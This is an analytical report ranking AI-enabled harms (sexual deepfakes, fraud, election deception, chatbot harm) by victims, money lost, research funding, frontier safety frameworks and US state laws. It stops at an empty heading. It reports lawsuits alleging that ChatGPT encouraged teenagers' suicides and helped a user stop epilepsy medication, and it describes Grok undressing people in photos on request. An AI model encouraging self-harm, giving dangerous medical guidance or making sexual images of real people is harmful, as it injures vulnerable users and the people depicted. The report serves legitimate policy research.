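Chatbots can harm their own users, an exception to the pattern Li and colleagues found. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). By December, the company faced 33 coordinated lawsuits. One came from a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son had died by suicide (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

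Some of the suits concern harms other than suicide, so the number of suits is not a count of suicides. In October, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new cases against OpenAI over mental health harms and the death of a 15-year-old. Other plaintiffs blame medical advice. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes a couple who say ChatGPT helped their daughter come off her medication before she died. No court has tested their allegation that this contributed to her death.

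It is hard to establish whether a chatbot caused a suicide, because someone already in crisis may turn to it for the same reasons that put them at risk. A court has to judge what would have happened without the conversation. Some of the lawsuits may therefore blame ChatGPT for deaths it did not cause. But there may be other deaths that nobody has linked to a chatbot, since a family can only sue if it knows about the conversations.

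Incident databases are particularly bad at recording gradual harm. A user who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never experience a single event that a journalist could report, a problem that *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* identifies in cases involving children. Li and colleagues recorded loss of life only five times and self-harm once in 499 incidents, but they published before most of these lawsuits, so their counts are weak evidence about the situation in 2026.

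### Four harms, four yardsticks

The figures below come from different years and places, and several cells have no usable number.

| Harm | Items | Victims | Money lost | Severity per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-image abuse | About 1.8 million sexualised images of women from Grok in nine days, some not of real people | 2.2% of adults in a ten-country survey in 2023 | No total | Isolation and lasting distress in interviews; average unknown |
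| AI-assisted fraud | No count of fake calls, videos and messages | 22,364 US complaints in 2025, not all about fraud | $893 million in those complaints | About $40,000 per complaint; emotional harm not measured |
| Election deception | 215 incidents in 50 countries in 2024, not all deceptive | No agreed definition of a victim | No total | Probably slight for each voter, possibly grave for a country |
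| Chatbot harm | No count of harmful conversations | 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI | No total | Death in the worst cases, with the cause unproven |

By number of items, sexual images rank first among the things people have counted. Fraudsters may well send more AI-written messages, but nobody has a total. Counting items is the weakest of the four measures, since many of the images may be versions of the same picture.

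Intimate-image abuse probably also ranks first by number of victims. The survey's 2.2% is 22,000 people per million adults, while the FBI fraud complaints come to about 66 per million US residents, or roughly 460 with the Consumer Federation's multiplier. But the FBI figure covers one year, while the survey asked about everything since the age of 18, and deepfakes had existed for about five and a half years. Spreading the survey's victims over that time gives about 4,000 per million a year, almost nine times the adjusted fraud figure.

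If nine out of ten people who reported deepfake abuse in the survey were mistaken, the rate would fall to 400 and the two harms would be about equally common. That rate is probably too low, because the survey left out still images. Surveying the same people about both harms would give much better evidence.

Election deception could overtake both if everyone who sees a fake counts as a victim, but that definition seems too broad. A stricter one would include only people who changed their vote or stayed home because of a fake, and nobody knows how many did.

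Fraud ranks far ahead of sexual abuse when harm is measured in money. The FBI recorded only $2.9 million in losses from AI-related extortion, the category most likely to include blackmail with fake nudes. Victims of sexual deepfakes can also lose work, as Rana Ayyub did, but fraud statistics don't include those losses. Any ranking by money gives most weight to people who have savings, so a fake nude of a 14-year-old might add nothing to the total.

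**Severity.** If the plaintiffs are right, chatbots have contributed to deaths, and nothing else in the table is as bad for the individual. There is no good way to rank fraud against intimate-image abuse. An older person may lose their life savings and a teenager may be afraid to go back to school, and the available figures do not put those harms on a common scale. Election deception is probably the least severe for the individual voter, though none of these figures measures the small chance of great damage to a whole country.

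Combining severity with the number of victims also requires deciding how many lesser harms are as bad as one death. Suppose that all 33 lawsuits concerned a death ChatGPT had caused, which is certainly an overestimate, and that a death were a thousand times as bad as being the subject of a sexual deepfake. The deaths would then be as bad as 33,000 people being the subjects of sexual deepfakes. Even a tenth of the survey's rate would mean nearly 80,000 victims in Australia alone, so intimate-image abuse would rank higher. Someone who considered a death a million times as bad could easily reach the opposite ranking. Better data would improve estimates of the number of victims but could not settle how much worse a death is.

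### In what sense did sexual abuse dominate?

The great majority of the deepfake videos that Deeptrace counted in 2019 were sexual, and sexual deepfakes still far outnumber known election fakes. Intimate-image abuse has probably also affected more people than AI-assisted fraud. It therefore dominated by amount of material and, less certainly, by number of people wronged. It did not dominate by financial losses or by reported incidents, since both datasets have at least twice as many cases of political manipulation as of intimate-image abuse.

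The broader claim, that AI did more harm to individuals than to elections, has better support. In Li and colleagues' data, sexualisation and financial loss together appear 98 times, against 95 for political manipulation. In Marchal and colleagues' data, sexual images and scams together have 74 entries, against 65 for opinion manipulation. These sums are rough, because some financial losses fell on companies, some sexual images showed celebrities, and one incident can appear under two headings. But news reports probably miss more private harm than political harm, so the real difference is likely larger.

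An official who relied on incident counts in 2024 could still have put political manipulation first in good faith, because it appeared in the news more often than sexual abuse did. But the official would have been wrong to assume that the counts showed how often each harm happened. *From Incidents to Insights* warns against this assumption because such data usually reflect how people report incidents more than how often they occur.

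## Where did the money go?

The best-documented spending on deepfake detection came from the US military, which budgeted roughly $180 million for it between 2016 and 2024. The stated purpose of this spending was not to protect elections, and officials had planned the largest annual budget before deepfakes existed. Money for victims is harder to trace because the available totals cover violence against women in general.

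### DARPA's budget, year by year

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities to do high-risk research for the US military. Its Media Forensics programme (MediFor) began in 2016, and David Doermann ran it before he testified beside Citron in 2019. GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI* describes software that checks a picture or video for inconsistent pixels, for breaches of the laws of physics, such as a boat with the wrong wake, and for conflicts with outside facts, such as the weather at the time. The software combines the results into one score.

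In May 2017, DARPA requested $28.9 million for MediFor for fiscal year 2018, which began that October. This was the largest request among the eight programmes that would share the same pool of money that year, according to DARPA's budget document, *Tactical Technology*. The first pornographic face-swaps appeared on Reddit about six months after the request.

DARPA's next budget, published in February 2018, added the task of dealing with "synthetic media created using generative adversarial techniques", a way of training AI to make convincing fakes, to the plan for that year. The arrival of deepfakes had changed what the researchers worked on, but their budget was still $28.9 million. For 2019, DARPA requested less, $23 million, because the work was moving from development to testing.

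A second programme, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), started in 2020. It looked for semantic errors, such as mismatched earrings in a portrait, and tried to work out who had made a fake and whether they meant harm. The amounts below come from DARPA's budgets and three versions of the Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2020, 2021, 2023).

| Fiscal year | MediFor | SemaFor |
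|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $17.0 million | |
| 2017 | $19.1 million | |
| 2018 | $28.9 million (budgeted) | |
| 2019 | $17.5 million | |
| 2020 | $5.3 million | $9.7 million |
| 2021 | Programme ended; no figure | $19.7 million |
| 2022 | | $23.4 million (requested) |
| 2023 | | About $22 million |
| 2024 | | $18 million (requested) |
| Total | About $88 million | About $93 million |

The totals are approximate because programmes do not always receive the amounts requested or forecast for them. MediFor received $17.5 million for 2019, about a quarter less than DARPA had requested, while SemaFor received $2.1 million more for 2021 than the previous year's briefing had forecast. If the requested and budgeted amounts in the table are wrong by similar proportions, the two programmes together cost between $160 million and $190 million. The 2023 figure is inferred from DARPA's request for 2024, which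 was $4 million less than SemaFor had received the year before.

News reports of contracts can't fill these gaps, because the contracts were mostly paid for from the same budgets. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SRI to develop new algorithms to help detect and defeat false information* reports an $11 million SemaFor contract, but adding it to the programme's budget would count that money twice. A contract's date also may not match the budget year the money came from. In August 2024, the Air Force ordered $19.3 million of work from Lockheed Martin to finish a SemaFor prototype, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to finish prototype system to detect and defeat disinformation* (2024). That is more than DARPA had requested for the entire programme that year, so some of it probably came from another year's budget.

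### What DARPA was paying for

DARPA described MediFor's purpose as judging whether media could be trusted "for military and intelligence purposes". An analyst might need to know, for example, whether someone had doctored a photograph of a missile site. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* reports that the agency's 2025 budget described SemaFor's purpose as defence against falsified media and "disinformation campaigns".

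It would be wrong to count the whole $180 million as election spending, because elections were one of several concerns. GovCIO Media & Research lists election tampering alongside evidence tampering, blackmail, propaganda and misinformation on social media. The congressional briefings of 2020 and 2023 warn that a fake could sway an election, and that one seeming to show American soldiers committing war crimes could incite violence.

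Counting this money as spending on sexual abuse would be at least as wrong. Neither briefing mentions sexual images, although the Congressional Research Service warns that deepfakes could be used to embarrass or blackmail elected officials and people with access to classified information. A fake nude would be an obvious way to do that. The briefings are about national security, so their narrow focus is understandable, but they don't cover an ordinary woman blackmailed in the same way.

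Some of the research also suited prominent people better than private ones. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*, Matt Turek, who managed both programmes, describes software that learned how particular "high-profile individuals", such as the president, move their heads and faces. It could then compare those movements with the ones in a suspicious video. This would not help a schoolgirl whose classmate had nudified a still photograph of her.

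Other tools from the programmes could have wider uses. Turek listed federal law enforcement and the Department of Health and Human Services among the agencies his team worked with. SemaFor ended in September 2024, and DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) notes that many of its tools are in a public repository. A police officer could use one of them in a child abuse case even if DARPA never budgeted for that. Biometric Update suggests that social media companies, newsrooms, fact-checkers and election officials could use the technology when a contractor brings it to market, but does not mention helplines or other services for victims.

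DARPA did fund other work more closely connected to sexual exploitation. Memex, a programme in the same part of its budget, developed tools for searching parts of the internet that ordinary search engines cover badly, and by 2016 human trafficking investigators were receiving some of them. DARPA spent $22.5 million on Memex that year, more than the $17 million it spent on MediFor. But Memex was also for work on terrorism, drugs and money laundering, and trafficking is a different crime from making fake nudes.

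### Companies, elections and AI safety

Facebook announced its Deepfake Detection Challenge in September 2019 and committed $10 million to it. The money paid for research grants, prizes for the best detection software, and a collection of videos made with consenting actors. Facebook wanted to identify videos altered to mislead viewers. That goal covers fake speeches by politicians and fraudulent advertisements, but it fits sexual deepfakes poorly because many are openly presented as fake.

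In May 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI created a $2 million fund whose stated purpose was much closer to elections. It paid to teach voters and vulnerable groups about AI. One recipient was an organisation that teaches older Americans to use technology, so some of the money may have protected people from fraud as well as from political fakes. The fund was about a tenth of what DARPA spent on detection in an average year, and tiny compared with either company's revenue, so it is better evidence of what the companies wanted to be seen supporting than of their overall priorities.

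These sums leave out most of what companies spent on elections. Meta used staff and computing to block image requests and remove covert influence operations, and also to remove intimate images. This spending is harder to find than a fund announced in a press release, because the salary of a moderator who works on both problems is part of a much larger internal budget.

Spending on AI safety is usually meant to prevent the most capable models from causing serious harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. In 2023, the British government put an initial £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. That October, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors announced a fund of more than $10 million for research on testing advanced models.

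Neither sum is election money, and counting it as such would overstate the case that officials neglected abuse. Some safety money also went to more immediate problems. The British institute later set up an £8.5 million grant programme on protecting society from AI risks, and the government named deepfakes and misinformation among the programme's subjects. Its projects could concern elections, fake nudes or both.

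Ordinary public funding for research on synthetic media also can't be assigned as a whole to either side of the comparison without checking the individual grants. A US law passed in 2020 directed the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated and synthetic media, according to the Congressional Research Service. The foundation also paid for part of Gibson and colleagues' work on nudification websites.

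### Money for victims and for research on abuse

The Sexual Violence Research Initiative, an international network of researchers, found that 0.05% of development aid in 2019 went to research on violence against women. The main donor countries gave about $150 billion in aid that year, and 0.05% of that would be about $75 million, over four times MediFor's 2019 budget.

The comparison makes spending on victims of deepfakes look higher than it was. The percentage covers aid to poorer countries for research on every kind of violence against women, including domestic violence and rape. Very little of that research can have concerned AI-made images in 2019, when the tools were still new. The percentage is good evidence that donors spent a small share of their budgets on research on violence, but it doesn't show how they ranked deepfakes.

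Grant applications give some idea of the demand for funding. In its 2023 call for proposals, the United Nations Trust Fund to End Violence against Women received 239 applications requesting $121.6 million, an average of about $509,000. The total does not measure how much help victims needed, since a small charity may not have had anyone to write an application, and other organisations may have asked for more than they expected to get. The proposals also concerned violence against women in general, so the total is no better than the aid figure as an estimate of a budget for intimate-image abuse.

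Services that deal directly with intimate images are a better match for the harm. The British charity SWGfL runs a helpline for adults whose intimate images have been shared without consent. In 2021 it launched StopNCII, a free service that Meta helped develop. A victim selects an image on their phone or computer, and the software creates a digital fingerprint of it. Only the fingerprint leaves the device. Participating companies compare it with images on their platforms and can remove matches, including AI-made ones.

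StopNCII shows why a service's effect can be larger than its budget suggests. Once the software exists, each additional victim can create a fingerprint of an image at little cost, and the platforms do most of the remaining work. SWGfL's total spending would be a poor measure of this effort because it includes the charity's other services and its online safety teaching in schools, but leaves out the platforms' costs. A service like this can help only victims who know about the image and have a copy of it.

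In 2025, UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, surveyed 428 women's rights and civil society groups and found that about a third had suspended or closed programmes on violence against women because of funding cuts. Most of these programmes had nothing to do with AI, but a woman who is afraid because of a fake nude may go to the same counsellor or legal adviser as a woman whose husband has beaten her. Cuts to general services can therefore affect both. The cuts came after several governments reduced foreign aid, and they are not evidence that anyone moved the money to deepfake detection or election work.

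### Why the totals do not give a ratio

The main sums are below. Each is for a different kind of thing.

| Funder | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA (MediFor) | 2016–2020 | About $88 million | Checking media for military and intelligence use |
| DARPA (SemaFor) | 2020–2024 | About $93 million, including $41 million known only as requests | Defence against falsified media and disinformation |
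| Facebook | From 2019 | $10 million committed | Detecting misleading AI-altered videos |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | From 2024 | $2 million | AI education for voters and vulnerable groups |
| British government | From 2023 | £100 million at first | Safety of advanced AI models |
| AI companies and philanthropists | From 2023 | More than $10 million | Research on testing advanced models |
| Aid donors | 2019 | 0.05% of development aid | Research on all violence against women |
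| UN Trust Fund | 2023 | $121.6 million requested by applicants | Projects against all violence against women |

Any comparison of spending on election deception and sexual abuse depends mostly on how one classifies the DARPA money. If all of it counts as spending on election deception, the total for that category is at least $180 million. If only funds that name voters in their purpose count, the total is $2 million. The total for abuse also depends on what one includes. Counting all research on violence against women could give tens of millions of dollars a year, while counting only grants that mention synthetic intimate imagery might give very little.

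Funders' own categories don't fully show where the money went. Aid donors have a standard code for ending violence against women and girls, but none for intimate-image abuse or abuse involving AI. Detection research is even harder to classify, because the same program can check a politician's speech, a fraudster's video call or a picture that a victim wants to prove is fake. Dividing its cost equally among those uses would be arbitrary, and assigning all of it to the use named in the grant's title would be worse.

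DARPA and Facebook, the two funders here with large programmes specifically on deepfakes, described their work in terms of deception, and neither made sexual abuse its stated purpose. This is fairly good evidence that abuse was a low priority in the early funding of detection, but weak evidence about total spending on victims, which would mostly have gone through helplines, police forces and the internal budgets of platforms. The record does not support the claim that funders spent ten or a hundred times as much on election deepfakes as on sexual ones.

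### What a grant-level study would need

A better study would choose its funders and years before looking at any grants. It would then collect records of every grant those funders made on synthetic media, online abuse and election integrity, not just those found by searching for "deepfake". The National Science Foundation and large private foundations would be sensible places to start, because they publish descriptions of individual grants.

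Two people should then read each description independently and record which harms the work addressed and what the money paid for, such as detection software, legal advice or counselling. A grant with several purposes should stay in a mixed category unless its budget shows how to divide it. The study could then report a minimum for each harm, counting only grants devoted to it, and a maximum that adds the mixed ones. If the maximum for sexual abuse were below the minimum for election deception, the study could conclude that sexual abuse received less money, however the mixed grants were divided.

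The researchers would have to count payments instead of requests and exclude contracts that only pass on money already in a programme's budget. They would also need the date of each grant to judge funders by what was known at the time.

Company budgets would be the hardest to trace. Meta, Google and X could report how many staff hours they gave to election fakes and to intimate images, but they have little reason to publish this. A regulator with powers to demand information could ask for the hours in a standard form, along with the number of reports in each category and the time taken to deal with them. Without these figures, even an accurate study of public grants could miss the largest budgets.

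## What did researchers study, and what did AI companies test for?

Computer scientists working on deepfakes have mostly built tools to detect fake media, and few have designed anything for the people shown in sexual images. Legal scholars and social scientists have given those people more attention. AI companies usually dealt with sexual images through content rules and filters, while their most prominent safety policies were about dangers such as biological weapons and hacking.

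### How the papers divide

In *Dealing with deepfakes* (2021), Godulla, Hoffmann and Seibert reviewed the early research. They searched five databases in April and May 2020 for work published since 2018, checked 833 results, and kept the 37 studies that were about deepfakes or gave them at least a chapter. Of these, 31 focused on risks.

Most of the studies came from computer science and law, and only seven came from the humanities or social sciences. The computer scientists mostly worked on detection, while most of the papers on pornography were by lawyers writing about the United States. Sexual abuse was therefore a recognised subject by 2020, but the people who wrote about it rarely built the tools. No study had interviewed the women in the videos, and the only two that tested human participants measured how well people could spot a fake.

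Four years later, Birrer and Just (2024), in *Spotlight on Deepfakes*, reviewed 79 empirical studies from five databases. They coded the studies by hand, using some preset categories and adding others as they read. The three problems that stood out were disinformation, pornography and the difficulty of detecting deepfakes. They found almost no evidence on how common deepfakes were, and some evidence that labels and public warnings could backfire by making people distrust all media. Their journal article on the same work, *What we know and don't know about deepfakes* (2024), concludes that many concerns about the technology come from alarmism.

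A later review of 261 studies, *Mapping the landscape of deepfake research* (Wang, 2026), gives some idea of how much work each theme attracted. It found that the studies focused mainly on politics and on identifying fakes. Most came from Western countries, with much less research on Asia, so researchers may have missed some of the worst sexual abuse. In August 2024, people discovered that students in more than 500 South Korean schools had been targets of sexual deepfakes, and over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors.

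Those figures for South Korea come from *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026), which also has the most detailed count of research papers. Raza ran 40 keyword searches and narrowed 13,159 records to 438 papers on deepfake detection published between 2017 and 2025, mostly in machine learning, computer vision and signal processing. A program then assigned each paper to one threat by scoring its title and abstract for keywords. Of the 389 papers that addressed a named threat, 276 (71%) were about face-swaps and similar videos of public figures, 111 were about cloned or synthetic voices, and one was about intimate images of private people.

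Nobody checked the program's labels against a sample coded by hand, but Raza set it to settle ties in favour of the rarer categories and calculated that face videos would still make up about half of the papers if every doubtful label were wrong. The search also returned few papers from conferences on computer security and human-computer interaction, where research on victims and platforms is more likely to appear. The count of one is therefore good evidence about mainstream machine learning, but it doesn't cover all research on the abuse.

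The 71% also does not measure research on political deception. Raza's "public-figure" category includes work on videos of paid actors, such as the collection Facebook commissioned for its detection challenge, and a detector trained on those videos has uses outside politics. The category for intimate images covers only private people, so it leaves out sexual deepfakes of film stars.

Raza also examined 13 widely used datasets, which researchers need to compare detectors. Ten contained faces, three combined sound and video, and none contained intimate images of private people. Researchers can't ethically share fake nudes the way they share actors' faces. As a result, those who want to work on the abuse have no standard test.

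The papers Raza collected offer no evidence that detectors good enough to catch the best face-swaps would also help victims by catching cruder sexual fakes, though they might. Raza looked for papers that had trained a detector on the standard face datasets and then tested it on intimate images, live calls or material from messaging apps, and found none. Detectors often lose accuracy even when researchers move them from one set of faces to another.

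Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, read a smaller sample more closely. They searched for technical defences against deepfakes published between 2020 and 2025, took the 100 most cited papers, and removed irrelevant ones, such as papers on detecting tumours. Of the 39 papers left, 34 never mentioned sexual images made without consent. The other five mentioned them in passing, and none of the 39 presented a defence designed specifically against them.

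The search required a word such as "detection" or "watermark", so it was bound to find mostly tools for checking authenticity. Other researchers have tried to stop image generators from producing sexual material. Fontana and colleagues cite SafeGen, a 2024 method that removes a model's internal representations of explicit images. Qiwei and colleagues are right that the most cited defences neglected the abuse, but their sample is too narrow to establish that computer scientists as a whole did. They also suggest that sexual images made without consent probably account for more than half of all generative AI use, but their sources counted Grok's pictures and deepfake videos, which can't support a claim about all uses of AI.

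Some academic work helped the abusers. Qiwei and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the forum Mr. Deepfakes, whose members often shared research papers. Members also linked to tools whose code cited 43 of these papers.

Definitions may have contributed to the neglect. For *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) used a language model to classify the definitions in 659 peer-reviewed papers, and 94.7% of the papers treated deepfakes as deceptive. Those papers could still have covered sexual abuse, because Liu and colleagues counted sexual images as deceptive. The only other category was "non-deceptive", meaning legitimate and open about the use of AI. A fake nude labelled "fake" fits neither category, because it is harmful but not meant to fool anyone.

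### What specialists in violence against women wanted to know

Researchers who specialised in online abuse of women did not rank AI at the top either. For UN Women's *Technology Facilitated Gender-Based Violence*, 350 experts ranked 75 research questions in five areas between December 2023 and January 2024. The organisers had reduced 481 suggestions to these 75. They asked the experts to consider whether research could answer each question, whether anyone would use the answer and whether it would fill an important gap.

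The two highest-ranked questions in each area do not mention AI. The experts wanted to know how common online abuse is, which laws and prevention programmes work, and how technology companies are held accountable. All of these questions apply to AI-made images, so the lack of any mention of AI is weak evidence that the experts thought the images unimportant. The experts may have seen AI-made images as a new method for a familiar kind of abuse, much as McGlynn and Rackley had in 2017.

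UN Women and its partners also reviewed English-language research from 2012 to 2022. Most of it measured the scale and effects of online abuse, and only a handful of studies tested ways to prevent or respond to it, so a government that wanted to spend more on victims in 2022 would have found little evidence about what to fund.

### Why a warning label does little for the victim

A deepfake detector learns from many real and synthetic examples, then estimates whether a new picture is real or synthetic. One method uses an image generator to reconstruct the picture, because generators tend to reproduce synthetic images more accurately than photographs. With watermarking, the generator hides a signal in everything it makes, and a matching program later checks for that signal. Provenance systems attach a signed record of where a file came from and how people have edited it.

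These tools all help people judge whether a picture is authentic. That can protect a voter from a fake recording of a candidate, if the warning arrives in time and the voter trusts it.

Suppose a boy makes a fake nude of a classmate and posts it in a group chat. His friends know it is fake, perhaps because they watched him make it, but they recognise her, laugh at her and pass it on. Nobody had to be deceived for this to happen, so his friends would learn nothing from a warning that the image is fake.

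Qiwei and colleagues distinguish harm to the viewer, who is deceived, from harm to the subject, who is depicted. Lack of consent makes a sexual image abusive, and authenticity is a poor guide to consent. Testing for authenticity would clear a real photograph leaked by a former partner and flag an AI-made nude that a woman created of herself. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 case, finding a label inappropriate because "the harms stem from the sharing and viewing of these images".

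Labeling a picture could even make things worse if a platform did so instead of removing it. But detection can help victims prove that a picture is fake, and it can help platforms that ban sexual deepfakes find likely cases. A watermark might also help investigators work out which service made an image, though the operator of a nudification site has little reason to add one.

Another idea is to protect photographs before anyone misuses them, by adding invisible noise that is supposed to make AI edits fail. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) found that earlier researchers had not tested these methods against nudification. When Qiwei's team did so, the methods mostly failed.

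### Guidance written for company models

In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, published a report called *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*. The report included a section on preventing sexual images of adults and children, but *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) argues that the methods it recommended would miss many of the tools used to make such images. These tools include freely available face-swapping models and nearly 200 nudification programs built on them.

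Much of NIST's report is about transparency, meaning labels, detection and records of origin. Ding and Suresh object that images from these tools often look fake anyway, and some already carry a label. They add that the section on sexual images treats adults and children together, although methods that work for one may not work for the other. Any sexual image of a child is illegal, so developers can check their training data against police databases of known material. A picture of an adult doesn't show whether she consented, which makes a similar database much harder to build. StopNCII partly solves this by letting victims supply digital fingerprints of their images.

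Their most important objection is that the advice depends on operators who may not want to follow it. NIST suggested blocking certain words in users' requests and having testers try to provoke harmful output. A nudification site may not ask for a written request, because the customer just uploads a photograph. Its operator also would not want to fix the problem testers found, because the product is meant to undress people.

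Ding and Suresh's short workshop paper covers only one document, so it doesn't show that all official guidance has these gaps. But the last objection applies much more widely, because any safeguard that depends on a developer's cooperation will fail when the developer wants the abuse to happen.

Open-weight models raise a related problem even when their developers mean well. A company that runs its own image generator can check each request, have the model refuse harmful ones, and inspect each picture before the user sees it. If the company publishes the model instead, other people can run copies on their own computers without the programs that check requests and pictures. They can also train the model further, which may weaken the safeguards built into it. The company can improve the next version, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

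Removing sexual material from the training data is harder for users to reverse, though it has limits too. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites research in which models could still generate child sexual abuse material after developers had filtered their data. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual fakes from one board on the forum 4chan over 41 days and found that open models with inadequate safeguards dominated production. People go to that board to request fakes from others who know how to make them, so the sample may overstate how much people use these models elsewhere, but it shows that abusers were using them on a large scale.

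Testing for this abuse is also harder than testing for most other harms. A developer can check whether a model writes propaganda by asking for some, but producing child sexual abuse material may be a crime even as a test. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) attributes the shortage of research partly to such legal barriers, to definitions that vary between jurisdictions, and to the effect of the material on researchers. It also notes that new laws ban models specialised for making abusive images, but there is no settled technical method for determining whether a model is specialised.

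### Why Grok was different

None of this excuses what happened with Grok. xAI ran the model on its own systems, so it could have checked every request and picture before Grok posted anything. xAI also had the same owner as the social network where the pictures appeared. The methods in NIST's report suited this kind of product. When xAI restricted the feature in January 2026, the share of pictures showing people in minimal clothing fell sharply, which suggests that much of the abuse was preventable.

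Earlier studies had mostly examined nudification tools, forums and the models themselves, as Fontana and colleagues point out, so less was known about image generators built into public social networks, such as Grok. But even without new research, xAI could have expected that users who could edit photographs of strangers would try to undress them, because DeepNude had shown in 2019 that there was demand for this.

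Large companies had done some work on the subject. OpenAI's report on DALL·E 3, its 2023 image generator, described tests for sexualised pictures and a filter to catch them. Ding and Suresh list Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that signed voluntary principles on image-based sexual abuse. This work was separate from the policies the companies presented as their main protection against dangerous AI.

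### The risks in the safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. If a model crosses a threshold, the company may have to add safeguards before releasing it, or not release it. The table compares some of these frameworks with the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

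| Document | Main dangers | Political manipulation | Sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Covered by persuasion | No category |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Hacking; biological and chemical weapons; AI that improves itself | Persuasion removed | No category |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | No category | No category |
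| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The same kinds of weapons; hacking; automated AI research; manipulation; loss of control | Covered by manipulation | No category |
| EU code, July 2025 | The same kinds of weapons; hacking; loss of control; manipulation | Covered by manipulation | Listed among other risks to consider |

These documents covered political manipulation better than sexual abuse, though not consistently. OpenAI's persuasion category covered attempts to change people's beliefs in general. In its 2024 tests of GPT-4o, the company measured whether the model's articles and conversations changed participants' opinions on political topics. There was no equivalent threshold for making sexual images of real people.

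In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. From then on, OpenAI left election deception to policies outside the framework, much as it had always done with sexual images. Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

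The EU code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they meet their legal duties for the most capable models. It requires signatories to assess the four dangers in the table and to look for others, and it lists child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent as examples. A company must therefore consider these harms, but it may decide that the risk from its model is too small in scale for the code to cover. xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security in the summer of 2025, a few months before users posted large numbers of sexualised pictures made by Grok on X.

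The International AI Safety Reports gave the abuse a more prominent place. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the large group of experts who wrote these reviews of the evidence for governments. The first full report, in January 2025, began its chapter on malicious use with harm to individuals from fake content, including sexual deepfakes, before covering the manipulation of public opinion. The February 2026 report also began its discussion of malicious use with fake content and crime. Both noted a lack of good data on how common such harms were. The experts clearly regarded the abuse as a risk of general-purpose AI, though the order of the headings may not reflect priority. The reports did not require companies to test for it.

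### Why companies kept sexual images out

The frameworks' stated purpose was to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's 2025 framework set a similar standard for severe harm. It also required that a tracked risk be plausible, measurable and substantially new, and that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy.

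The harm from sexual deepfakes is plausible and measurable, and victims may never be able to remove every copy of an image. It falls short of the standard mainly on severity, because no single image kills thousands of people. A severity threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models are too dangerous to release, but it leaves out harm that is large only when added up across many victims, so a company could apply the standard correctly and still release a product that wronged a million people.

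There is also a practical argument for the division. Capability thresholds are useful when a more powerful model would let someone do what they couldn't do before, such as make a biological weapon. Small, old models can already produce convincing fake nudes, so testing whether a new model can would give an obvious answer. Filters, account bans and quick removal of images are more likely to reduce the abuse. OpenAI and Anthropic could reasonably handle it in usage policies without thinking it trivial.

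A usage policy tells customers what they may not do, but doesn't by itself oblige the company to check before release that its safeguards work. xAI's policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people when Grok started editing photos to undress them. A release test could have measured how often the image editor carried out such requests, and xAI could have set a rate above which it would not launch the product. A few testers could have run this test without forecasting a catastrophe, using only some photographs of consenting adults and the requests that users were likely to make.

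## What did legislatures pass, and in what order?

US states began legislating on both sexual and election deepfakes in 2019, and more states have since passed laws on sexual deepfakes than on election deepfakes. The totals were close in 2024, a presidential election year. In the first half of 2025, states passed five times as many laws on sexual deepfakes as on political ones, and Congress passed its first criminal law on deepfakes, which was about intimate images.

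### The first state laws

Virginia acted first. In early 2019 it added deepfakes to its revenge-porn law, according to MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*, a tracker run by a firm that follows state legislation for its clients. In June Texas banned deceptive videos made to influence an election. In October California passed two laws, one that let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves and another that restricted fakes of candidates shortly before a vote.

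Other states varied in whether they legislated first on election deepfakes or sexual deepfakes. Texas passed its election law four years before it made sexual deepfakes of adults a crime. Hawaii and Georgia legislated on sexual deepfakes in 2021. Hawaii added an election law in 2024, but Georgia's election bills kept failing. According to the *Tracker* kept by Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, Virginia still had no election law in June 2026 because its governor had vetoed two bills the year before. Minnesota covered both subjects in a single act in 2023.

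By the end of 2023, nine states on MultiState's list had passed laws on sexual deepfakes, though Louisiana's protected only minors. MultiState may have missed some laws, so nine is a minimum. Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* counts five states with laws on election deepfakes by then. These numbers suggest that legislators did not wait until they had dealt with elections to address sexual deepfakes. Still, most states had passed neither kind of law six years after the first face-swaps appeared on Reddit.

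### A close year, then a wide gap

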